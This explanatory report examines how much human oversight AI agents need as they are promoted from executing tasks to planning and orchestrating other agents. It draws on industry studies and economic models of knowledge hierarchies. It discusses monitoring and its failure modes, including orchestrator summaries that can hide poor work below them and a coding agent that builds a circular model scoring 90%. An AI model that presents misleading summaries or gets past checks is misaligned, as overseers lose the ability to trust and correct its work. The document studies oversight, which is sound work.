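# How Much Human Oversight AI Agents Need as They Move from Execution to Planning and Management

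## What oversight consists of, and what changes when an agent is promoted

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to direct, watch, check and correct them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person dictating each step. Such systems are recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that its staff used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors, and that from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. By late 2026 companies were also letting agents write plans and direct other agents. Anyone who runs an agent has to decide how many human hours to spend overseeing it, with enough to catch its mistakes but not so many that it saves no time.

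### One agent, three jobs

Promoting an agent changes what a company lets it decide, though the underlying model may stay the same. At a company that sells booking software, for example, a developer might at first choose one fault that customers have reported, such as an invoice that shows the wrong date in Australia, and give it to an agent. The agent finds the cause, changes the code, runs the tests and hands back the change. At this stage it is a worker, an agent that does assigned tasks. A few months later, the company lets it read all sixty fault reports and decide each Monday which faults to fix and how, for instance whether to patch the invoice or replace the component that handles every date in the product. It is now a planner. Later still, it becomes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns and supervises other agents' work. It passes faults to eight other agents, some of which do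 their own choosing and planning, and reviews what they return before anything reaches customers.

All three arrangements require oversight effort, meaning human time spent instructing, watching, checking, correcting and answering agents. Instructing counts even though it comes before anything can go wrong. If a developer spends an hour writing a careful request so that they can skim the result, that hour is oversight effort.

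### Settling and checking

Organisations have supervisors for two reasons, either of which would be enough. First, some cases exceed what a subordinate knows or has the authority to decide, so a supervisor has to settle them. Even a perfectly careful clerk needs a manager to approve a refund above the clerk's limit. Second, subordinates make mistakes and cut corners, so someone has to check their work. This includes the work of a clerk with no refund limit, who can still mistype figures.

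An exception is a case that the level below cannot settle, or is not allowed to settle, by itself, and escalation is passing that case up to a higher level, human or AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Economists call an organisation a knowledge hierarchy when its lower levels solve the common problems and pass the rare or hard ones upward. Verification is checking whether an agent's output or decision is acceptable. Handling escalated cases and verifying work both take up a supervisor's time, so both limit the span of control, which is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor has.

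The agent raises an exception only when it recognises that it has reached the limits of its knowledge or permissions. If it fails to recognise this, only a check will find the problem.

Promotion first changes which exceptions reach a person. The worker at the booking company stops to ask small questions, such as whether it may edit a function that other teams use, or whether "wrong date" means the day or the time zone. Once the company makes it a planner, the agent is allowed to settle most of these itself. It still asks about priorities, such as which of two large customers has to wait, or whether to go a month without new features to make the product cleaner. There are fewer of these questions, but each takes longer to answer, partly because the person no longer has the details fresh in mind. An orchestrator also receives exceptions from the agents below it and settles many that used to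 reach a person, so people now learn of those only if they go and look.

Checking changes more when an agent is promoted. A reviewer can test the worker's fix by looking at whether the Australian invoice shows the right date. A planner might choose six faults out of sixty, and to judge that choice the reviewer has to consider the fifty-four left out. No test will settle whether one of those mattered more. The agent can also carry out a bad plan flawlessly, and then every later check on the code will pass. With an orchestrator, the person has to judge both how it divided the work and whether its own reviews were any good. If it accepts poor work from the eight agents below it, the person may still receive a tidy summary.

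It isn't obvious whether promotion raises or lowers the hours of oversight an agent needs, because the person overseeing it has fewer decisions to judge, but each one takes longer and has larger consequences.

### What people who supervise agents do

Most writing on the oversight of agents is about what people ought to do, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what developers said they did. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Every participant used agents for professional work at least weekly, twelve of them daily, and thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, because developers elsewhere hesitated to talk about confidential projects. Since the participants were a small group of heavy users, describing agents that were more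 than a year old by the end of 2026, the study is good evidence that certain kinds of oversight exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The researchers also acknowledge that the four forms of oversight they found partly follow from their questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. Developers write a file of standing project instructions, forbid certain code libraries, list things the agent must never delete and set what it may do without asking. The paper calls this a priori control. Some participants put a lot of time into it, while others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little real control either way. The paper suggests this is partly because most of them steered the agent through individual prompts and seldom used standing instructions.

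Next, in joint planning, or "co-planning", the developer and agent draft a plan together and argue over it. The developer breaks the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes writes the crucial lines by hand to show what is wanted. One participant had learned from experience not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later and decide differently in another. It is hard to know how much detail to give. Another participant compared instructing an agent to describing a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that trip, whereas a good programmer would have added a setting for how long the stop lasts.

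Participants rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning, and a few skimmed it. They relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run, and when they did catch an agent going astray, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to redirect it. The paper suggests that the tasks may have been so small and quick that there was little to watch.

Participants talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent do as it liked on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Review takes a lot of work because reviewers have only a shallow understanding of code they did not write; one developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. After each correction,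 developers felt they had to read everything again, since the agent might have altered something else. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which the paper lists among several shortcuts that trade thoroughness for speed.

In nearly all of these accounts, the agent is a worker and the developer is the planner. Joint planning also reduces the effort that other forms of oversight take, since small, separately testable pieces need little monitoring and are quick to review. When the agent becomes the planner, the person gives up the task that kept this effort low. Runs get longer, which removes the reason for not monitoring them, and the person must also review the plan. This is an inference from the interviews, not something Dhanorkar and colleagues measured, but it is a reason to doubt that oversight habits formed with worker agents will carry over to planners.

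### How far up agents had moved by late 2026

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on who plans and who executes. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning or execution, and credited it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished, while execution decisions settle details such as which files to edit and which commands to use. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt overall, about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more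 than 80% of the execution decisions.

These percentages count every decision equally, so choosing a product's architecture weighs no more than choosing what counts as "done" on a small repair. The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is presumably where agents plan and delegate most. The finding that Claude made 30% of planning decisions is therefore probably an underestimate for agent use as a whole.

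In the same study, the classifier rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, regardless of job title. Only 15% of sessions with novices ended in verified success (hard evidence such as passing tests), compared with 28 to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices failed with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The comparison holds the kind of work and its estimated value constant, but experts may differ in other ways. An hour of oversight seems to be more useful when it comes from someone who knows the subject, and most of the gain comes from moving beyond novice.

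OpenAI tracks how often agents finish tasks from its researchers without human intervention, and it published its latest figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise may come from people learning which tasks to hand over. The rate measures only how often agents complete tasks that people chose for them.

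The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. At that average, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent running time.

OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, has better evidence on planning. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. The amount of text is a weak guide to who makes the important decisions, since a decision as large as cancelling a project can take one sentence. It is more telling that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed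 at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's own estimate sounds like a larger step up. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task was graded fully autonomous, but more than 90% of the work was graded "collaboration" or higher.

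"Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. Whoever wrote the prompt had already decided that the task was worth doing, so the 26% is best read as the share of work in which Claude acts as a very independent worker and does some planning of method. Because Claude also did the grading, the 26% should be treated as approximate, though the grading is less likely to account for the rise from under 1%.

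Choosing experiments is planning, and agents had caught up with people at it by October 2026, at least on bounded problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 expert researchers the same eight AI research problems and the same budgets. The models only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. With a budget of 40 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip), Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the expert baseline. Across the 20 models, the study's measure of how efficiently a model uses computing time had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the experimenters set the problems, the results were easy to verify, and the models succeeded through shallow or moderate optimisation, without novel ideas.

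Deciding which problem deserves the effort is a separate task. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 machine-written proposals with what researchers in four areas of computing went on to publish. The agents fell well short, more in turning research directions into concrete approaches than in finding the directions people took. Both benchmarks treat human preference as the right answer, so an agent with better judgment than the humans would also lose marks. Even so, an agent that designs good experiments for a given question may be a poor judge of which questions to pursue,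 and a company might reasonably let it design experiments well before letting it choose the questions.

Orchestrators are the least measured of the three. OpenAI's September count of agents running at once included agents that other agents had launched, so orchestration was clearly happening, but none of these figures separately measures how well an agent supervises.

### The quantities to estimate

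Someone setting the oversight for a particular agent can't read the answer off any of these averages. They need estimates of their own: how many decisions the agent makes in a week (*D*), how many hours a person takes to examine one (*h*), and the coverage (*c*), which is the share of decisions that a person actually examines. Then there is the detection rate (*d*), the share of faults in examined work that the examiner finds, and the loss from a fault that gets through (*L*). If a fraction *f* of decisions are faulty and the examiner picks cases at random, then

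weekly checking time = *D* × *c* × *h*

weekly loss from missed faults = *D* × *f* × (1 − *c* × *d*) × *L*

Time spent on instructions and exceptions comes on top.

Review hours alone are a misleading measure of oversight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the worker at the booking company makes 100 fixes a week, five of them faulty. A developer examines half of the fixes, at twelve minutes each, and finds 80% of the faults in them. The review takes ten hours, and three faulty fixes get through. If each takes two hours to correct, the loss is six hours a week. Now suppose the planner makes five planning decisions a week, one of them bad. The developer examines all five, at two hours each, and spots the bad one half the time. This review also takes ten hours, but if a bad plan wastes forty hours of work, the expected loss is twenty hours a week, even though the developer reviews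 every decision.

Decisions and hours are easy to log, but coverage is harder to measure because the available counts tend to measure something related instead. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found, across 1,819 users, that academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. That count would miss a scientist who read an answer closely and had nothing to add. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer, though staff also see some of the work in their own sessions.

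The detection rate is the hardest to know, because a fault the examiner missed looks like sound work until something breaks. Oversight can therefore fail without anyone noticing. A manager who approves every plan within seconds has examined almost none of them. Oversight is nominal when a person has the power to approve or stop work but seldom has the time, information or ability to change the outcome.

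## Estimate the total human time: models of firms that pass hard problems upward

Checking is only part of the human time a company has to plan for. People also do the work the agent can't do, redo what it gets wrong, and settle the cases that nobody lower down can. Economists have a model that adds up these hours for a firm of human workers and managers, and several have recently added AI to it.

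### Workers, experts and the cost of asking

The economist Luis Garicano published the model in 2000, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, which explains why a firm would become a knowledge hierarchy. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, because most people would hardly ever meet the rare ones. The firm therefore keeps a few experts, who explain the solution when a worker gets stuck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions".

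In these models a worker is a human employee, unlike the worker agent at the booking company. Suppose the company's junior developers can handle 60% of fault reports alone, and an expert can explain each of the others in half the time a junior spends on a whole report. Each junior then takes up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of an expert's day, so one expert can support five juniors. If the juniors could handle 80% of reports, one expert could support ten. If they still handled 60% but explanations took twice as long, one expert could support only two and a half. The span of control therefore depends on how often people ask and how long each answer takes. A firm can widen it by hiring workers who know more, but they cost more, so the firm should stop when a little more worker knowledge costs as much as the expert time it saves.

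Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a later version of the model to the earnings and organisation of US lawyers. They estimated that working in hierarchies raises the industry's production by at least 30%. Their data broadly fit the model's predictions, but the 30% estimate depends on the model being right about why law firms have a hierarchy.

In Garicano's model, workers always know when they are stuck. They never hand over a wrong answer believing it to be right, so nobody needs to check their work. The model therefore includes the time experts spend resolving exceptions but no time for verification.

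### Adding an AI whose work needs checking

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, which they revised in March 2026, add an AI that makes mistakes. In their main case it takes over the easiest problems. Human workers check everything it produces, redo whatever is wrong, and solve the remaining problems themselves with help from experts. One problem arrives per unit of time, and that unit is how long a worker needs to solve a problem by hand. Difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 1. The symbols are:

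- r, the share of problems the AI does, which are those with difficulty from 0 to r;
- h, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong (in the earlier formulas *h* stood for hours per decision);
- t_v, the worker time needed to validate one AI output;
- t_r, the worker time needed to redo a wrong one;
- t_c, the expert time that one consultation takes;
- x, the workers' knowledge, meaning the hardest difficulty they can solve alone;
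- w, the basic wage for a unit of anyone's time;
- k, the premium for knowledge, so that a worker earns w + ½kx² and an expert, who can solve everything, earns w + ½k.

Workers spend 1 − r on the problems the AI leaves to them. On each of the others they spend t_v validating and, with probability h, a further t_r on rework. This gives

worker time = 1 − r + (t_v + h t_r) r

A problem is too hard for a worker with probability 1 − x, and each such problem costs a consultation, so

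expert time = (1 − x) t_c

The span of control is worker time divided by expert time. The formula for expert time does not include r, because the AI takes easy problems that would never have reached an expert. Experts' workload falls only if the firm hires workers who know more.

To find how much the workers should know, the firm compares two costs. Raising x slightly adds kx × worker time to the workers' wages and saves (w + ½k) t_c in experts' wages. The two are equal when

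x = (k + 2w) t_c / (2k × worker time)

AI raises x by reducing worker time, which is in the denominator. With fewer workers, the firm pays the premium for knowledge fewer times and can afford better people. A more reliable AI raises x further because it leaves less rework, so the firm needs even fewer workers.

Xu and colleagues also assume that a worker can recognise an error only in work they could have done themselves, so x must be at least r. If the formula gives a lower value, the firm hires workers with x = r.

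In one of their illustrations they set k = 0.8, w = 0.25, t_c = 0.5, t_v = 0.4 and t_r = 0.8. These values show the shape of the results and don't come from measurements. Suppose also that the AI gets one output in five wrong, so h = 0.2. When it does half of the tasks, worker time is 0.5 + (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.78. The formula for x then gives 0.52, expert time is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the span is 0.78 / 0.24, or about 3.3. The same steps for other values of r give:

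| AI's share of tasks (r) | Workers' knowledge (x) | Worker time | Validation and rework within it | Expert time | Span | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 0.75 |

If the booking company received 100 fault reports a week, each needing two hours by hand, it would use about 259 human hours a week without AI and 150 with an AI that did 80% of the reports. Of those 150 hours, 40 would go on reports the AI can't do, 64 on validating its work, 26 on redoing it, and 20 on expert help. Handing over 80% of the reports would therefore save 42% of the time, and validation and rework would make up 60% of the remaining hours.

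Better accuracy would make little difference. If the AI at r = 0.8 never made a mistake but the company still validated everything, validation would take 52% of human time. That time comes mostly from the policy of checking every output, so a company that wants to save much more time has to check fewer outputs or check them faster. Xu and colleagues require full validation because a single error can cost far more than the task is worth, for instance by damaging a client relationship.

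The hours also become more expensive. Between the first and last rows of the table, total time falls by 42% but total wages fall by only 23%, because everyone who remains has to know more.

The span first dips slightly, to 3.25 when r is about 0.43, because the AI replaces workers faster than it reduces the need for experts. It then climbs, but the jump to 6.5 comes almost entirely from the rule that x must be at least r. At r = 0.8, the cost comparison alone would give x = 0.63 and a span of 3.5. Under the rule, the firm must hire workers with x = 0.8, who rarely need an expert.

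The figure of 6.5 is the number of human workers per human expert, not the number of agents one person can supervise. Each AI output takes a worker 0.56 units of time on average, so a worker who did nothing else could deal with about 1.8 outputs in the time it takes to do one task by hand, whatever r is.

Xu and colleagues conclude that firms in the early stages of adopting AI may need as many senior people as before, or more. They support this with two employment studies. One found that early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment there held steady or rose. The other found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10% within six quarters and left senior employment largely unchanged. Both results fit the model, but neither shows that the need to check AI output is the reason.

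### When the AI takes the expert's place

An agent that moves up stops doing the easy tasks and starts dealing with the hard ones that others pass on. Xu and colleagues have a case close to this, in which workers take their exceptions to an AI before they take them to a person. The AI can answer questions up to difficulty r_e, and human experts answer the rest. Whenever a worker acts on the AI's advice, a human expert validates the result, which takes t_v, and if it is wrong the expert explains the right answer, which takes t_c. Expert time becomes

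(1 − r_e) t_c + (r_e − x)(t_v + h t_c)

An AI expert saves human time only if t_v + h t_c is less than t_c, meaning that a person can deal with the AI's answer faster than they could give the answer themselves. With the numbers used above, t_v + h t_c is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and t_c is also 0.5, so the AI expert saves no time, however much it knows. In contrast, an AI with the same error rate and checking time saved 42% of human time when it did the workers' tasks.

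The results differ because the check replaces different amounts of human time. When the AI does a task, 0.56 units of validation and rework replace a full unit of labour, but when it gives advice, 0.5 units of validation and correction replace a conversation that would also have taken 0.5, which saves no time. Senior people often add value through short interventions, and checking an agent's version saves time only if the check is even shorter. This is a reason to expect an agent to save less time in a senior role than its success in a junior one would suggest.

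Suppose an expert can validate an answer in 0.2 units instead of 0.4. Each AI answer then takes 0.3 units of expert time on average, and the AI is worth having once r_e exceeds about 0.33. But because workers can get answers more easily, the firm hires less knowledgeable ones (0.24 instead of 0.41), and they ask far more questions. Just after adoption, expert time rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and the span falls from 3.4 to 2.8. Expert time returns to its old level only when r_e reaches 0.65, and at r_e = 0.8 it is 0.27, about 10% below that level. The firm still gains because it pays its workers less.

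A company that kept its existing workers would avoid the initial rise. At r_e = 0.8, its experts would need 0.22 units of time, 27% less than before. Someone planning a promotion should therefore ask whether the company also plans to hire less experienced people because the agent can help them. If so, the experts' hours may go up.

In the main version of this case, the best level of worker knowledge depends on t_v + h t_c, the expected time needed to deal with one AI answer, and not on r_e. A more capable AI takes questions away from human experts, but the marginal question takes just as long to check. Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which more capable AIs make fewer errors, and there the firm keeps lowering its workers' knowledge as the AI improves.

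The AI in this role settles exceptions, as a promoted agent does, but it doesn't choose tasks or direct other agents. The workers who consult it are still human.

### AI workers, co-pilots and solvers across an economy

Ide and Talamàs study an economy in which any firm can rent AI agents, all with the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can work alone, work under a human who handles the problems it can't solve, or act as a "solver" that handles the problems human workers can't solve. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice, as a co-pilot.

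Whether people move up or down depends on how the AI's knowledge compares with theirs. If autonomous agents know about as much as the old human workers, they make routine labour cheap, and some human workers become solvers. If the agents know about as much as the old solvers, the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work, and AI answers many of the questions they used to handle. In this model, AI that takes over execution moves people up into supervision, as is commonly expected, only while it knows no more than the old workers did.

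When worker-level agents arrive, the most knowledgeable solvers also end up with smaller teams. This happens because they switch to agents from human workers who could solve more problems themselves, so more problems are passed up to them.

The span, or the number of workers one solver can support, is 1 / ((1 − x) t_c), as in Xu and colleagues' firm before AI, but x is now the knowledge of the workers being supported, whether human or AI. If agents can solve 80% of problems and each question takes 0.5 units of the solver's time, one person can support ten agents. But Ide and Talamàs assume that agents, like Garicano's workers, never submit a wrong answer, so the solver spends no time on the problems agents solve themselves. If the solver also had to validate those answers at 0.4 units each, every agent would take up 0.32 units for validation as well as 0.10 for questions, and one person could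 support only about 2.4 agents instead of ten.

The same assumption affects their comparison of autonomous and non-autonomous AI. They prove that total output is higher when AI is autonomous, because limiting AI to advice leaves computing power idle, although the least knowledgeable people do better when AI only advises. The model assumes that autonomy adds no errors and no checking. Output might still be higher with autonomous AI if the model included both, but the proof doesn't establish that.

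A firm in this economy never puts AI agents in both layers. All the agents have the same knowledge, so an AI solver couldn't solve any problem that the AI worker couldn't. Orchestrators often run on the same model as the agents below them. Such an orchestrator might help by dividing up the work or because it holds information that the others lack, but it can't add knowledge, so a problem that the agents lack the knowledge to solve will still end up with a person. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs find that a weaker AI can remain in use alongside a stronger one if it needs much less computing power. A stronger orchestrator could then answer questions from weaker workers that need less computing power.

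### A human or an AI in each position

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, take a different approach. Their paper, from July 2026, describes a firm with any number of managerial layers above a layer of line workers. Each position can go to a human or an AI, and the firm picks whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost:

risk-adjusted cost = direct cost + λ × risk

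Here λ is the weight the firm gives to risk. For a person, the risk includes mistakes, absence and leaving the job. For an AI, it includes unreliable output, rule violations and damage to reputation. The AI's direct cost includes a share of its training cost, and that share shrinks as the firm deploys the AI more often.

In an invented example, a human manager costs 60 for a task and carries a risk of 5, while an AI costs 10 and carries a risk of 40. If λ, the weight on risk, is 1, the totals are 65 for the human and 50 for the AI, so the firm gives the whole task to the AI. If λ is 2, the totals are 70 and 90, so the whole task goes to the human. As λ rises, the task switches from the AI to the human all at once. The two share the task only if their totals are equal or an added constraint, such as a minimum human share, requires it.

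Banerjee and colleagues also show when AI would lead a firm to have fewer layers. A firm with 64 line workers and three layers of management, in which each manager supervises four people, has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers. With two layers and a span of eight, it would need only nine. AI makes the shorter hierarchy at least as good if, whenever the firm has more layers than would be best with humans alone, it can remove one without raising its lowest risk-adjusted cost. The result depends mostly on that condition. The calculation doesn't account for whether a manager has time to supervise eight subordinates.

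This model is the least informative of the three for estimating oversight. It doesn't include exceptions passed upward or let the firm choose how much to spend on monitoring. The risk figure has to come from outside the model, but it depends on monitoring, because checking an AI's work lowers its risk and raises its cost. A company could use the model to decide who should fill a position after working out how much checking each candidate needs.

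### What happens when the assumptions fail

The estimate in the table is the most useful of these, but it depends on three assumptions that may not hold for a real agent.

One assumption is that validation catches every error. In the earlier formulas, this means setting both coverage and the detection rate to 1. This assumption makes some of Xu and colleagues' results look strange. With the numbers above, as long as the AI does only tasks that the existing workers could have done, it is worth using even if almost 75% of its output is wrong. That makes sense if workers find and fix every fault, but hardly anyone would want such an AI if a few faults got through.

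If workers instead find 80% of the faults, about three in every 100 problems end with an undetected error at r = 0.8. Worker time falls from 0.65 to 0.62 because workers don't redo work when they miss its faults. If they find only half the faults, worker time falls to 0.58 and eight in every 100 problems end with an undetected error. A company that looked only at hours would conclude that its oversight had become more efficient.

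Counting the damage from undetected faults reverses this. With 80% detection, each task the AI does saves 0.47 units of worker time before losses and lets through 0.04 faults. The saving disappears if an undetected fault wastes more than about twelve times as much time as the original task takes. With 50% detection, the limit is about five times. For the two-hour fault reports, these limits are about 24 hours and 10 hours. So without perfect validation, the total in the table leaves out the time lost to undetected faults, and the rule for deciding whether to use the AI no longer holds. The formula for worker time still estimates the time people will log, provided rework covers only the faults they find. The detection rate may also change over time, since people's attention drops when errors are rare.

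Another assumption is that the people who validate the AI's output know at least as much as the AI. A company that brings in an AI with r = 0.8 may keep its existing staff, whose knowledge in the example is 0.41. About half of the AI's output is then harder than anything they could have produced. If they find none of the faults in that half, eight in every 100 problems end with an undetected error, even though a person has looked at every output. The span of 6.5 no longer holds either, because it came from hiring workers with x = 0.8. If the AI also knows more than the experts, nobody meets the requirement. Xu and colleagues keep this requirement even when they let the firm choose how much its experts know.

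The rule that x must be at least r is too strict for some work. A developer can see whether the Australian invoice shows the right date without being able to find the fault in the code, and a good set of tests can check work that the person using them couldn't have written. Anthropic's study of coding sessions also suggests that a supervisor can be useful with less knowledge than the agent has, since most of the gain in success came from moving beyond novice. Where tests exist, the company may not need to hire such expensive validators, and total wages would then fall further than the model predicts. The rule is still a sensible starting point for work without tests, which includes most plans.

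The last assumption is that problems arrive ready-made. In Xu and colleagues' model, one problem arrives per unit of time, and solving it is worth 1. Ide and Talamàs state that their model doesn't explain where opportunities for production come from, and Banerjee and colleagues take the task as given. None of these models includes decisions about whether a problem is worth solving, or mistakes in those decisions.

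This assumption also leaves out the time people spend giving instructions. In the example, each task the AI takes over saves 0.44 units of worker time, which is 53 minutes for a fault report that takes two hours. A developer who needs longer than that to explain what they want would do better to fix the fault themselves.

It also assumes a fixed amount of work. Total human time per problem falls from 1.30 to 0.75, but a company that can solve each problem in less time will probably take on more of them. If it takes on 73% more, its people work as many hours as before. This is more likely with a planner, which can find tasks for itself, than with a worker that waits to be assigned them. The prediction that human hours fall as the AI does a larger share of tasks therefore holds for each problem, but may not hold for the company's total hours.

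For planners and orchestrators, the most serious gap in these formulas is that they leave out the choice of problems. If a planner picks six faults that didn't matter and its workers fix them perfectly, the formulas would still give six successes. They can estimate the human time needed to execute a plan, including checks on the finished work, but not the time needed to judge the plan. That time has to be budgeted separately, and t_v can't be used to estimate it, because t_v is the time someone takes to check a solution to a problem that somebody else has already chosen.

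## Estimate what it costs to check a plan rather than a finished piece of work

The cost of checking a plan depends on how much the reviewer has to find out, and each promotion adds to that.

### What the reviewer has to find out

A reviewer can compare an output with a specification, as the booking company's developer does with the Australian invoice. With a plan, the reviewer has to question the specification itself, asking whether the agent understood what the company wanted, picked the right tasks, and missed something better. Suppose two hotel chains are about to decide whether to renew their contracts, and the agent has chosen the six faults that the most customers reported. The plan is sensible and well written. To see that it is wrong, the reviewer has to know about the renewals, find out which faults bother the hotel chains, and read enough of the other fifty-four reports to see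 what the agent passed over. The best option might not be in the reports at all, if a phone call would satisfy both chains.

Most of that information is outside the plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, the files involved, and ways to test the result. These help a reviewer judge how the agent will do the work, but they don't show which other tasks it could have done. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents give them for approval. One described a plan that could never have worked because of a network constraint documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Participants often checked only whether the agent had understood their request,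 especially when they didn't know the code.

Someone reviewing an orchestrator also has to check whether the orchestrator gave each task to an agent that could do it, and whether its reports are true. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a capable agent may wrongly assume the agent below it is just as capable and give it a task that is too hard. The lower agent may be reluctant to object. In a long chain, each agent may carry out any instruction that isn't plainly forbidden, so a small misreading of what the person wanted gets passed all the way down. The orchestrator's summary won't reveal these problems, so the reviewer has to open some of the work and compare it with the summary.

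### What makes a check expensive

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Four of them (complexity, cost, resource requirements and constraints) mostly concern doing the work. The other seven help explain why two checks can differ so much in price, as the booking company's fix and plan illustrate:

| Characteristic | Fixing the invoice date | Choosing the week's six faults |
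|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: how easily someone can validate the result | A test shows the right date | No test shows that the other faults mattered less |
| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of preference | Hardly at all | Managers may disagree about priorities |
| Contextuality: how much outside information the task needs | One report and the code | Contracts, sales plans and all sixty reports |
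| Uncertainty: how unclear the situation and the chance of success are | The developer can reproduce the fault | Nobody knows how customers will react |
| Duration: how long the work takes | An hour | A week |
| Reversibility: whether someone can undo the effects | Restore the old code | Nobody can get the week back |
| Criticality: how bad a failure would be | A wrong date on some invoices | A lost contract |

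Checking takes more work when feedback comes late, because the reviewer has to predict the result instead of looking at it. Late feedback also slows the reviewer's learning. A reviewer may discover a bad fix the same afternoon they approve it, but may discover a bad set of priorities only after the contracts lapse, when they have already approved a dozen more.

The reviewer also has to check how tasks depend on each other, because each task can look fine when the connection between them is wrong. In a test case from *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent collecting reviews read the ones already on file but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before it updated a spreadsheet. People had difficulty seeing this in the final output, but a view of the workflow showed the missing link. A plan with six tasks has 15 pairs of tasks that might affect each other, and a plan with twenty has 190.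 The reviewer has to work out which pairs matter, though most won't.

Before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email, deleting a database or making a trade, a reviewer has to be available to check it. If the agent only drafts emails, the reviewer can read them whenever it suits them, or read only one in five.

Of these problems, the lack of an agreed test may add the most to the effort of checking a plan. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a coding agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model scored about 90% or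 more, but that score did not show whether it could predict who would leave. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and eleven of those models had this flaw. Two experts and no novices recognised the circularity in their own model.

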